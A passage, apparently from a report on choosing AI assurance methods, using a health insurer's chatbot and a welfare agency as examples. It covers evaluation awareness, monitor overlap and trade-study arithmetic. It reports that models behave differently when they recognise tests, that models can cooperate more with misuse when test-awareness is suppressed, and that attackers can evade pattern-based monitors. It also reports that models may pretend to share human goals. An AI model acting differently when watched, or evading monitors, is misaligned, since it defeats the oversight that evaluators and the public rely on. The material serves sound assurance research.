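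However, compliance fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real, so the models didn't simply behave well for graders and badly otherwise. Perhaps any mention of consequences made them more careful. The effects also varied widely between models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points, yet only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording had a statistically significant effect. When Nayan and colleagues scored the same answers by searching for keywords, they found only one significant effect, so a team with a crude scoring rule could easily miss such effects.

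*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a more direct experiment on that model. Researchers suppressed the activity inside the model that represents being tested. Some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with misuse, while most other results barely changed. The model may behave worse when it believes nobody is testing it. Alternatively, noticing something artificial about a request may help it recognise misuse, in which case the experiment removed a useful safeguard. For a later model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour.

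The insurer can work out the worst-case effect of its chatbot recognising tests. Suppose the chatbot passes 3,000 trials without a dangerous answer, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it recognised 41% of the trials as tests, and its behaviour in those trials revealed nothing about real use, only about 1,770 trials would count. The bound would weaken to roughly 1 in 590. This loss would be moderate, and much smaller than the error from sampling the wrong kind of question.

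A paired test can show whether a chatbot gives better advice on benchmark questions than on members' messages. The team writes 200 urgent situations in two versions, one in the style of its benchmark and one in the style of a member's message, and clinicians judge whether each answer tells the person to seek care at once. The test measures good advice because dangerous answers are too rare to compare directly. Suppose the chatbot gives the right advice only in the benchmark version for 12 situations and only in the member's version for two. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so the team should discount the benchmark and rewrite its questions.

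Rewriting test questions may only partly stop models from recognising tests. Nayan and colleagues found that several models had been recognising the format of test questions more than their purpose. One model's score for identifying tests fell from 0.68 to 0.51, close to guessing, once format no longer gave the answer away. But probes on models' activations could still separate tests from real use almost perfectly, even after rewrites had made the models' own judgements unreliable, so a model that can't identify a test when asked may still process it differently.

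### The evidence changes when the model does

Some methods take their evidence from by-products of the model, such as its activations or the reasoning it writes before an answer. These can change when a developer trains a new model, even if the monitor stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor reliably than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

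The insurer's vendor may replace the model behind the chatbot with little notice. This affects a monitor that reads only the chatbot's answers less than it affects a probe, which engineers have to retrain for every new model. But if engineers tuned the monitor on the old model's blunt bad advice ("you don't need a doctor"), it may miss the new model's bad advice if that is subtler ("most people find this settles by Monday").

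To retest a monitor that reads text after each model update, the team has to produce new dangerous answers for the 60 situations in the original test. This means instructing the updated model to give bad advice in each situation and having a clinician confirm that it did. Rerunning the monitor on the 60 recorded answers would be useless, because the text hasn't changed and the result wouldn't either.

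Sixty cases are enough to detect a large fall in the monitor's detection rate. Suppose the monitor used to catch 95% of such answers, and the team treats seven or more misses as a warning. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false warning is 3%. If the rate has dropped to 80%, the team will notice 97% of the time, but if it has dropped only to 90%, they will notice about 39% of the time. The insurer should run this check before it accepts an update, so its contract has to let it stay on the old model for a few weeks.

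### The test examined the wrong unit

An accurate test of a model, product or company can still mislead people who apply its results to something else. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole from only one part or a simplified version of it. They describe four ways it happens.

An auditor may examine the most visible system and miss a riskier one. AI companies keep many versions of their models, including internal tools and versions for particular customers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters. Even a perfect audit of the filters on Anthropic's public product would have missed that gap.

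The system may also change after the test. Even if the tested model stays the same, somebody can edit its instructions, relax a filter, connect a new source of documents or send some users to a different model. For the insurer, a new benefits guide that says "book a routine appointment first" could mean that a good test result no longer holds.

Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. Suppose the chatbot always ends its reply to chest pain with the emergency number, but the mobile app shows only the first 300 characters of a reply. The chatbot and the app would each pass their own tests, but the member would never see the number. Conversely, good controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low.

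The last kind of error concerns security. A company may protect its public interface well but leave the servers that store its models exposed. A thief could then copy a model and run it without the safeguards the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues say these errors are not rare, though they infer this from how AI companies work rather than from a count of failed audits. They recommend assessing the company as a whole, and having every finding list its assumptions and expire when one of them no longer holds. The insurer could state in its benchmark report that the result applies only to a specific model version, set of instructions, document collection and filter threshold. A program could compare that list with the live system every night and mark the report out of date when they differ.

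Before launch, the team should also send a sample of urgent messages through the finished product, on both a phone and a computer, and judge what appears on the screen. This test is somewhat less precise than testing the model alone. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as a test expands from a model to a system and then to several interacting agents. But the rougher measurement is more useful for the insurer's claim, because members never use the model by itself.

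### People do not act on the result

An alarm or an audit finding prevents harm only if someone responds to it. The best controlled evidence on individual reviewers in this area is Anthropic's permission experiment, in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Approving was nearly always right in that job, so a tester who approved everything would have been wrong only once. The insurer's reviewers would be in a similar position if most alarms were false. More capable reviewers don't necessarily solve this, since AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap shows that AI investigators can also fail to use good evidence.

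Whole organisations can also fail to act on what an evaluation finds. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public responses to outside evaluations of the most capable models. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports released between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case led to binding action.

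An outsider could confirm a company response to only 25 of the study's 179 findings. Companies didn't necessarily ignore the other 86%, because the study doesn't count fixes that a company made quietly or announced without crediting the evaluator. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal rules for response, repair and follow-up, like those for food, medicines and transport. A rule that requires only an assessment isn't enough. Under New York's Local Law 144, for example, an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

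The insurer's red team would prevent 16 of the expected 40 dangerous answers a year if it exposed the causes of half of them and engineers repaired 80% of what it found. If the faults were in the vendor's model and the vendor repaired only 14% of them, the red team would prevent about three. The 14% is the share of confirmed public responses in the Belfer study, which is pessimistic, but the insurer has no better figure until it asks the vendor what happened to earlier reports. The insurer may do better to direct the red team at the instructions, documents and filters, which its own engineers can change.

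The insurer can test its reviewers by planting known dangerous answers in their queue. If the reviewers stop 24 of 30, the true share of dangerous answers they stop is probably between 61% and 92%. The planted answers have to be as rare as real ones. With one real case in every 14 alarms, 30 planted answers need a queue of about 420 alarms. In a queue of 60, reviewers would expect every second alarm to be dangerous and would check more carefully than they do in normal work.

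A second test measures deference, the tendency to accept an AI system's verdict over one's own judgement. The team chooses 40 bad answers that the monitor wrongly passed as safe and shows the monitor's verdict to only half of the clinicians reviewing them. If those without the verdict reject 32 of the answers and those with it reject 20, seeing the verdict has lowered the detection rate by 30 percentage points. The insurer could then hide the verdict until the clinician has recorded a judgement.

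For tests and audits, the equivalent is an advance agreement. Before the red team starts, the insurer can write down which results would delay the launch, who decides, and how many days the engineers have to respond.

### Measuring the gap before launch

All the tests so far check for problems that somebody has already imagined. To find other problems, the insurer needs to test with real messages and real staff, and it can introduce both in stages without putting many members at risk.

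The team can begin by replaying real conversations. It samples call-centre records, removes personal details, gives the chatbot the member's side and has clinicians judge the new replies. A random sample may include too few long calls or calls in other languages, so the team can take extra ones and then use the formula for d to give each type its true weight.

Replayed conversations keep traces of whoever wrote the original replies. Li and colleagues removed the last replies from real conversations and had another model rewrite them. Even when they replaced the last nine messages, which model wrote the original replies still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. The insurer can reduce this problem by keeping only each member's opening message. Either way, a replay can't show what the member would have said next.

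In shadow running, a new system works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. Members continue to call the insurer's staff, while the chatbot drafts an answer to each question and only the test team sees the drafts. If urgent questions arrive at the rate the insurer expects for the chatbot, there would be about 1,500 in four weeks. If none of the drafts answering them were dangerous, the team would have the evidence it needs for the chatbot's share of the claim, a failure rate below 1 in 500. Clinicians would need 50 hours to read these drafts at two minutes each.

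To count the monitor's misses, the clinicians have to read the drafts it passed as well as those it flagged. Dangerous drafts will be too rare to measure how often the monitor catches them, so the team can use a broader category, such as any reply to urgent symptoms that leaves out the emergency number. Suppose the clinicians find 60 such replies and the monitor flagged 48 of them, or 80%. In the laboratory it caught 95% of the same kind of error.

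The team can use this difference to adjust its laboratory scores downward. If the monitor's detection rate falls as much for dangerous answers as for the broader category, it will be about 80% in use, and the monitor would prevent 32 dangerous answers a year instead of 38. A result of 48 out of 60 is compatible with a rate anywhere from 68% to 89%, so the number prevented could be between 27 and 36 a year.

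Applying the first monitor's correction to a method that had no pilot gives different results depending on how the team describes the gap. Suppose a second monitor caught 80% in the laboratory. The first monitor kept 84% of its detection rate, and if the second did the same, it would catch 67%. But the first monitor's misses also rose fourfold, from 5% to 20%. If the second monitor's misses rose fourfold, from 20% to 80%, it would catch only 20%. Both calculations describe the first monitor's loss correctly, and the data don't show which one applies to the second. The insurer should run both monitors in shadow on the same drafts, which adds little work because the clinicians have to read the drafts only once.

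The next step after shadow running is staged release, in which a small group uses the real product first. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI released Astra first to selected customers. Selected users may not be typical. Volunteers, for example, are likely to be more comfortable with technology than other members, and perhaps healthier. If the insurer wants to learn how the chatbot works for everyone, it should choose its first 5% of members at random.

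About 83 urgent conversations are expected in the first month. A fault that affects 1 in 20 of them has a 99% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that affects 1 in 500 has only a 15% chance. The release is therefore a poor test for rare failures, though a good one for things that no earlier stage could show, such as how members reply to the chatbot, whether they follow its advice and whether the night staff answer alarms. The insurer should decide beforehand what would make it stop the release, and check that someone can switch the chatbot off within minutes.

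## Combining the measurements into a choice

After the tests and pilots, a team has figures for harm prevented, answers delayed and money spent, all in different units. To choose a method, it has to remove the options that can't be the best choice, put the remaining figures on a common scale and decide how much weight to give each one.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in an invented example smaller than the insurer's. A public agency has $500,000 and ten weeks to assure an assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits. It worries most about answers that wrongly discourage eligible people from applying, and the law requires it to monitor for such answers. The agency is considering a grey-box audit, benchmarks with light monitoring, a red team with light monitoring, and a full runtime monitor with human review. It could also do nothing new.

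### Removing options that can't win

Before scoring the options, the team removes any that break a constraint. The audit would cost about $1 million, twice the budget, and doing nothing new would break the law.

Next the team looks for dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If a second red-team supplier would find fewer harmful answers than the first and charge more, no set of weights could make it the better choice, so the team can drop it without debating weights. This is safe only if the scores are reliable. If the suppliers' detection rates are 70% and 65%, each with a margin of ten points, the second supplier may be the better one, and the team should keep it in reserve.

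None of the three remaining options dominates another. The full monitor prevents the most harm but costs the most and delays the most answers, while the benchmarks are the cheapest and prevent the least harm.

### Scaling the scores

To make the figures comparable, the team gives each option a score from 0 to 1 on each criterion:

score = (measured value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

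The agency chooses the worst and best values for each criterion before it sees any bids. These are 0% and 100% of harmful answers prevented for safety, 20% and 0% of harmless answers delayed for performance, and costs of $500,000 and $0 for feasibility. Cost can represent feasibility here because all three options fit into ten weeks. The table gives the invented measurements, with scores in brackets.

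| Option | Harmful answers prevented (safety) | Harmless answers delayed (performance) | Cost (feasibility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with light monitoring | 40% (0.4) | 2% (0.9) | $50,000 (0.9) |
| Red team with light monitoring | 70% (0.7) | 2% (0.9) | $250,000 (0.5) |
| Full runtime monitor with human review | 90% (0.9) | 10% (0.5) | $300,000 (0.4) |

The formula treats every step along a scale as equally valuable, which may be wrong. The agency's phone line might easily handle calls about late answers when fewer than 5% are late, but become overloaded above that. Smith, Son and colleagues (2007), in *Ameliorating Mental Mistakes in Tradeoff Studies*, recommend drawing a curve for each criterion to show how value changes with the measurement. They report that most of the trade studies they saw in industry didn't use these curves.

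### Setting weights by the range at stake

The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends swing weighting, which takes into account how much the best and worst options differ on each criterion. People often misread a weight as a criterion's general importance. Almost everyone at the agency would say that safety matters most, but if every option prevented 90% of harmful answers, safety couldn't help anyone choose between them.

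To set swing weights, the team asks managers to imagine an option at the bottom of every scale, one that prevents no harmful answers, delays 20% of harmless ones and costs $500,000. If they could move only one scale from bottom to top, the managers would choose safety, so the team gives that move 100 points. The managers judge that cutting the cost from $500,000 to nothing is worth 60 points, and that cutting delays from 20% to none is worth 40. The team divides each score by the total of 200 to get weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for feasibility and 0.2 for performance.

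The three options cover only part of each scale. Their safety scores run from 0.4 to 0.9, so with a weight of 0.5, safety can add at most 0.25 to the difference between two totals. Feasibility can add at most 0.15 and performance at most 0.08. If the team changed the safety scale to run from 40% to 90%, it would have to give safety 50 points instead of 100, because the managers would be judging a swing half as large.

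Weights imply trade-offs, which managers may find easier to judge than the weights themselves. With these weights, the agency would pay about $83,000 to prevent another 10% of harmful answers. It would also consider a rise of one percentage point in delays as bad as a fall of two points in the share of harmful answers prevented. If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a year and 1,000 of the answers are harmful, one harmful answer counts the same as about 50 delays. A manager who thinks that losing a month's benefit is far worse than 50 short waits should ask for different weights.

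### The weighted sum

The team multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

total = (safety weight × safety score) + (performance weight × performance score) + (feasibility weight × feasibility score)

The red team's total is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.68. The monitor's total is 0.67 and the benchmarks' is 0.65, so the red team leads by 0.01. The scores have only one decimal place, so that lead is too small to justify choosing the red team.

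### How easily the winner changes

If the safety weight is w and the team splits the rest between performance and feasibility in the same ratio as before, 2 to 3, the benchmarks total 0.9 − 0.5w, the red team 0.66 + 0.04w, and the monitor 0.44 + 0.46w. The red team has the highest total only if w is between about 0.44 and 0.52. Below that range the benchmarks do, and above it the monitor does.

If one manager wants a safety weight of 0.40 and another wants 0.55, the first prefers the benchmarks and the second prefers the monitor. Averaging their weights gives 0.475, which puts the red team first, although both managers ranked it second. The red team may be a fair compromise, but the managers should know that they are compromising.

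The managers might find it easier to argue about money. In this example, the red team is the best choice if the agency would pay between about $67,000 and $92,000 to prevent another 10% of harmful answers. If it would pay less, the benchmarks are the best choice, and if it would pay more, the monitor is.

The choice also depends on how much weight delays get. If the agency decides that one harmful answer is as bad as 500 delays instead of 50, and keeps the ratio between the safety and cost weights, the performance weight falls to about 0.02. The monitor then comes out ahead, scoring 0.71 to the red team's 0.63.

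Changing the scores can change the result as easily as changing the weights. If a pilot lowers the red team's safety score from 0.7 to 0.5, its total falls to 0.58 and the monitor leads. If the pilot also lowers the monitor's safety score from 0.9 to 0.6, the monitor's total falls to 0.52 and the benchmarks lead with 0.65. The agency should pilot the benchmarks as well, because they would lose the lead if their safety score fell below about 0.26.

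*Examples of Mental Mistakes Made by Systems Engineers While Creating Tradeoff Studies* (Bohlman and Bahill, 2014) recommends finding the inputs that matter most by multiplying each input's current value by the rate at which the total changes with it. For the monitor's safety score, this is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the largest figure for any score in the example. A 10% fall in that score would therefore lower the monitor's total by 0.045 and put it in last place. A 10% fall in the red team's safety score would put the red team last instead. The agency therefore has more reason to check these two scores than to refine its estimate of delays.

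The team can also estimate how likely the leading option is to be the best. Suppose each safety score has a standard error of 0.05, about what the red team would get from a test on 80 planted faults. If the errors are independent and the other inputs are correct, the red team has about a 55% chance of being the best of the three. The team should present all three options to the decision-maker, as NASA advises for near-ties.

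### How the arithmetic can mislead

Counting the same thing twice can change which option wins. Suppose the agency adds staff effort as a fourth criterion, also with 60 points. Most of each option's cost is staff time, so the options score the same on effort as on cost. After the team rescales the weights to sum to 1, the benchmarks win with 0.71, ahead of the red team's 0.64 and the monitor's 0.61. Bohlman and Bahill found a student team that set separate limits of 15 amperes, 120 volts and 1.8 kilowatts, even though the first two multiply to give the third. Smith and colleagues suggest grouping related criteria under one heading with a single weight.

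Good scores can also offset an unacceptable one, as they did for the probe that the insurer couldn't run. If the benchmarks cost nothing and delayed no answers, their total would be 0.70 and they would rank first, although 60% of harmful answers would still reach the public. The agency can prevent this by setting a minimum, such as preventing at least half of harmful answers. But that minimum would exclude an option that prevents 49% and keep one that prevents 51%, even if the test isn't precise enough to distinguish them.

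Adding an option can change the order of the others when a team scores each measure by giving 0 to the worst option on the list and 1 to the best, as many teams do. The agency's team avoided this by fixing the ends of its scales in advance. With the original weights, the common method would give the red team 0.56 and the benchmarks and the monitor 0.50 each. Suppose the team then adds a column for doing nothing new, for comparison. Doing nothing prevents no harm, delays no answers and costs nothing, so it stretches all three scales. The benchmarks rise to 0.63 and the red team to 0.60, while the monitor stays at 0.50. The benchmarks now rank first because of an option that the agency can't legally choose. Recalculating the swing weights for the new scales would restore the original order.

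The choice of formula can also decide the winner. Smith and colleagues list four common ones and say that others have proposed dozens more. In the product formula, the team raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The red team still wins with 0.67, but the monitor falls further behind, to 0.63, and the benchmarks get 0.60. An option that scores zero on any criterion gets a total of zero, which gives some protection against hidden failures. In the compromise formula, the team multiplies each score by its weight, raises the results to a chosen power, adds them and takes the matching root. With a power of two, the monitor wins with 0.48 to the red team's 0.42, because squaring gives extra credit for its very high safety score.

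The weighted sum is reasonable if a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another at a constant rate. If the agency thinks an extra delay matters more when safety is poor, it needs a different formula. The agency should choose the formula before anyone knows the scores.

### Mistakes in engineers' trade studies

The people who supply the numbers make mistakes too. Smith and colleagues examined about 200 trade studies from a university course and industry, and compared them with psychology experiments on how people choose. They described 28 mistakes that could affect a study. Bohlman and Bahill later searched for the same mistakes in 110 student projects, about two dozen studies by government contractors and three public studies. They found 12 of the 28, with more than 800 examples in the student projects alone. The other 16 may also be common, because many mistakes don't show up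 in the final documents.

Some teams hardly tested their conclusions. In one project with seven designs, the students' only sensitivity test was to swap the weights for performance and cost, from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7. This moved the last-ranked design to first. Other teams copied a similar one-weight test from their textbook, although the course had taught them a better method.

Some teams also made plain errors. The weights in one table added up to 0.826 instead of 1. In another project, spreadsheet errors produced a three-way tie at 76.6, when the raw scores and weights in the table give 83.5, 78.7 and 74.6. Doing nothing scored a perfect 100 in the same table, which should have worried the team. Smith and colleagues say that if doing nothing wins, either the requirements or the structure of the study is probably wrong.

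Several teams measured something easier than what they wanted to know. Some students designing a trainer to teach baseball players to judge a ball's spin proposed to measure its success by batting averages. A team comparing assurance methods might count a red team's findings when it wants to know how much harm the red team prevents. Bohlman and Bahill accept a substitute measure if the team says it is using one.

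The psychology experiments suggest other risks. Researchers asked doctors and legislators in Ontario, along with neurology specialists, which of two patients should have an operation first, and 38% chose the older man. When others were also given a third patient, who resembled the younger one, the older man stood out and 58% chose him. If the agency adds a second red team to its list late in the study, people might similarly favour the monitor for no good reason.

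Preferences can also depend on the type of question. In another experiment, 67% of people chose the more expensive of two road-safety programmes. When the researchers left that programme's price blank and asked people to fill it in, fewer than 4% gave $55 million or more. The agency could ask its managers both for weights and for the most they would pay to prevent harmful answers, then discuss any mismatch.

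The wording of an option can also change how people judge it. Smith and colleagues found that people liked an option that left 90% of children happy but disliked one that left 10% unhappy. "Prevents 90% of harmful answers" probably sounds better than "lets 10% through", so the team should describe every option the same way. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) warns that this effect gives power to whoever presents the information. It recommends explaining the reasons for a choice, which can reveal how much the wording influenced it.

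People also tend to repeat a test when they dislike the result and keep only the second result. If the monitor does badly in one test and well in the next, the team should record both results unless it can show what went wrong in the first test.

Most of the experiments behind this evidence weren't about trade studies, and Smith and colleagues say that testing every bias in that setting could take decades. Most of the documented mistakes come from students on one course. Neither paper reports how often a mistake changed which option won.

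### Does the exercise expose assumptions or hide them?

A sceptic seems to have plenty to criticise in the agency's example. Changing the weight on safety from 0.43 to 0.45 is enough to change the choice between the benchmarks and the red team, and nobody can say which weight is right. A manager who already has a favourite could probably find reasonable-looking weights to support it, and the decimals would make the choice look more scientific than it was.

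The usual reply is that an informal discussion involves the same judgements, but nobody writes them down. With the table, colleagues can tell a manager who wants the benchmarks that the choice makes sense only if preventing another 10% of harmful answers is worth less than about $67,000. They can then argue about that figure. According to the UK guidance, the method's most important benefit is that people can see how preferences change under different assumptions. Smith and colleagues likewise treat the result as a recommendation, which the decision-maker must combine with the organisation's goals and values.

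The choice can depend on how the measurements are weighted, as an imaginary trade study of the Titanic's lifeboats illustrates. The programme manager wanted 20 boats and the chief designer wanted 64. The same scores lead to different choices when each man's weights are applied. The manager's choice is most sensitive to the weight for cost, and the designer's to the weight for the share of people who would fit in the boats. The two men could at least have seen what they disagreed about. They might also have questioned the legal minimum of about 16 boats, because it came from an 1894 rule for ships of over 10,000 tons and the Titanic was a 46,000-ton ship.

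This defence of trade studies is persuasive, but only if teams do the study before the decision and let other people read it. A later chapter by Smith and others quotes a 1999 conference tutorial, which reported that Bahill had asked several major aerospace companies for examples of their trade studies and had not found one. By 2014 Bahill had collected about two dozen from contractors, but the reports were proprietary, which limits how far they can expose assumptions to people outside the team.

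### An early scoring system for assurance methods

Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, made an early attempt to score AI assurance methods in a common way. They reviewed more than 200 papers published between 1985 and 2021, and gave each one a point or no point on ten metrics:

- whether the method is specific to AI
- whether the paper describes a formal method
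- whether it declares successful results
- whether it provides a large dataset
- whether the method suits large, real systems
- whether the paper declares success in assuring the AI system
- whether the method is free of obvious limitations
- whether it could work for other AI systems
- whether someone has applied it to a real problem
- whether the paper compares it with other methods

The total is the number of points. Two papers scored ten and 14 scored nine.

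The system is simple, and Batarseh and colleagues published the detailed scores, so readers can check or reweight them. They designed it to help people find useful papers in a confusing literature. It probably does that better than counting citations, which they rejected because the data were incomplete.

The ten-metric score is much less useful for choosing a method to buy. No metric covers the detection rate, the false alarm rate or the price. The metrics for declaring successful results and declaring success overlap heavily, as do those for suiting large, real systems and having a real application, so a paper can earn four points for roughly two achievements. Two of those points depend on the authors' opinion of their own work. All ten metrics count equally, so a method that nobody has compared with an alternative can still score nine out of ten.

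The agency could use the scores to make a first list of methods, then measure those methods itself. It could also borrow the yes-or-no format for its constraints, such as whether a method works without access to the model's internals.

### NLR's framework: levels instead of totals

*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes a newer approach that avoids adding up scores. The framework, developed at NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, covers ten areas, including safety, security, legal liability, efficiency and environmental impact. Assessors rate a design in each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. A design rated unacceptable in any area goes back for changes, however good its other ratings are.

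The assessment has seven steps. The team sets its objectives and criteria, describes the whole system including the people who use it, and lists conditions that may vary, such as unusual weather or a distracted operator. It builds critical scenarios from those conditions, assesses each area, and considers the ratings together. If the results are too uncertain for a decision, the seventh step is to improve the data or methods and assess again.

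When the assessors can't tell which of two levels applies, they record both. In the agency's study, a weighted sum would reduce a red-team safety score of "somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7" to a single number. In NLR's format, the assessors would record the same score as "tolerable or acceptable", so the decision-maker would see that they were unsure.

Stroeve and colleagues tried the framework on a prototype assistant for air traffic controllers at Alicante Airport in Spain. The assistant predicts when aircraft will land and suggests an order for landings and take-offs, which the controller can accept or reject. Developers have tested it in a simulator, but the airport doesn't use it. At the first design stage, the assessors couldn't rule out any of the three levels for any of the five areas they examined. By the second stage, they had ruled out "unacceptable" for four areas, including safety.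 The fifth, responsibility and liability, could still be unacceptable, partly because a controller might be liable after following bad advice.

The assessors then used the ratings to suggest changes. For example, adapting the assistant to each controller's style could make it more efficient, but might also increase the controllers' legal risk and make the assistant less useful for safety. They also proposed putting wrong suggestions into the simulator to see whether controllers notice them, which would reduce uncertainty about safety. The prototype did not move on to tests in a working control tower. If a design passes, the team turns the assumptions behind its ratings into requirements for the next stage.

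The framework paper also reports how much effort its methods took. Simulation with real controllers took eight people about 90 days, or up to 720 person-days. The other six methods in the paper's table took about 75 person-days altogether. Teams choosing assurance methods seldom get comparable figures like these, though these come from a single project.

Levels avoid some problems of the weighted sum but make it harder to choose between acceptable options. Suppose the agency calls a score of 0.6 or more acceptable and one between 0.3 and 0.6 tolerable. The benchmarks are tolerable on safety and acceptable on the other two criteria, while the red team is tolerable on feasibility and acceptable on the rest. Someone still has to decide whether better safety is worth the extra $200,000. Stroeve and colleagues say that a design fails if it has "too many" tolerable ratings without a suitable trade-off,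 but they give no number.

They acknowledge that they haven't compared the framework with other approaches, and that their trial relied mainly on qualitative methods. The framework also excludes generative AI and systems that keep learning during use, so the agency couldn't apply it to a chatbot without changing it. The agency could still turn its assumptions into requirements. If the monitor's safety score of 0.9 assumes that reviewers respond within an hour, the agency can include that response time in its staffing plan, and recalculate the score if it can't hire enough reviewers.

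## Combining methods and deciding when to buy more evidence

The agency's weighted sum scores each method separately. If the agency can afford two methods, it shouldn't simply buy the two with the highest scores, because they may find mostly the same faults.

Suppose a team plants 20 faults in test copies of the assistant. A red team finds 14, a benchmark finds 12, and a lawyer who reviews the assistant's source documents finds eight. The red team is the best single method, but the best pair is the benchmark and the lawyer, which together find 18 faults because the lawyer finds six that the benchmark misses. The red team finds only four that the benchmark misses, so those two together find 16. The red team and the lawyer also find 16.

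### How often two methods miss the same fault

If two methods miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all faults, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this formula to safeguards around a language model. If each method misses 10% of faults, both miss 0.01 + 0.09r. That is 1% if their misses are independent (r = 0), 5.5% if r is 0.5, and 10% if they miss exactly the same faults (r = 1). A supplier who multiplies the two miss rates and advertises 1% has assumed that r is zero.

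As with separately written programs, two methods' misses can be correlated simply because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose one fault in ten is hard, and each method misses 55% of the hard faults and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 3.25% of faults escape both methods, more than three times the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

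Adding a method also adds false alarms if the team acts whenever either method flags a case. Two methods that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases will together flag about 9.8% if their errors are independent, and 7.4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Two-stage monitors reduce this problem but miss some additional harmful cases.

### Measured overlap between monitors

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between monitors that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a monitor should block. One monitor was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and four others were language models.

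Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The text patterns missed more than either model, at 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the harmful actions were missed by both the patterns and one of these models. A buyer who chose the two monitors with the lowest miss rates would have had four times as many joint misses as one who paired that model with the text patterns.

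Improving one method doesn't necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern monitor's miss rate fell by about a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed.

The results also depended on whether referrals to a human reviewer counted as catches. One language model referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions instead of blocking them. Counting referrals as misses reversed five of the study's conclusions. A team should count a referral as a catch only if a reviewer will look at it in time.

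The pattern monitor isn't always a good choice to combine with a language model. It missed 53% of the harmful actions in one of the three collections, which covered cloud systems and other areas its patterns weren't written for. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the monitors, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. Yang also had too little data to establish that the patterns and the language models fail independently.

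Buying monitors from different companies may not help much. Yang found no clear advantage from mixing vendors when the records showed which model had answered. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards and couldn't show that any two of them failed on usefully different inputs.

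A team can measure the overlap between its methods by counting joint misses, the cases that every method misses, in its side-by-side test. This requires a larger test than measuring a single method does, because joint misses are rarer. If two monitors both miss the same three of 60 dangerous answers, the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

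Nobody can run this test on AI systems that don't exist yet, so researchers have to reason about which weaknesses different methods share. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven alignment techniques, or ways of building AI systems so that they don't cause harm. They checked each one against seven failure modes, or conditions in which it might not keep a system safe. These techniques aren't assurance methods, but shared weaknesses matter in the same way for both.

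Combining techniques can greatly reduce the chance that all of them fail, depending on how correlated their failures are. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai found the most overlap between three techniques that fit easily into current training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with feedback from an AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three might fail in five of the seven conditions:

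- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, developers change the internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both could fail if models generalise dangerously. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice.

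Dung and Mai rated the techniques by argument and from published research, without running experiments, and they call the results highly exploratory and uncertain. Their ratings also can't be converted into a value of r, because two techniques might share five failure modes that rarely occur.

The agency can look for shared weaknesses in its own methods in the same way. If everyone works from an outdated copy of the benefit rules, the benchmark will have wrong reference answers, the red team will misjudge what it finds, and the monitor's reviewers will approve bad advice. A lawyer could find this problem in an afternoon by comparing the copy with current law, but buying all three methods wouldn't solve it.

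### Layered defence and a simple backup

Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but they think it is hard to show how much diversity helps a particular system. If two components each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 100 million demands. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take about 300 million trials without a joint failure.

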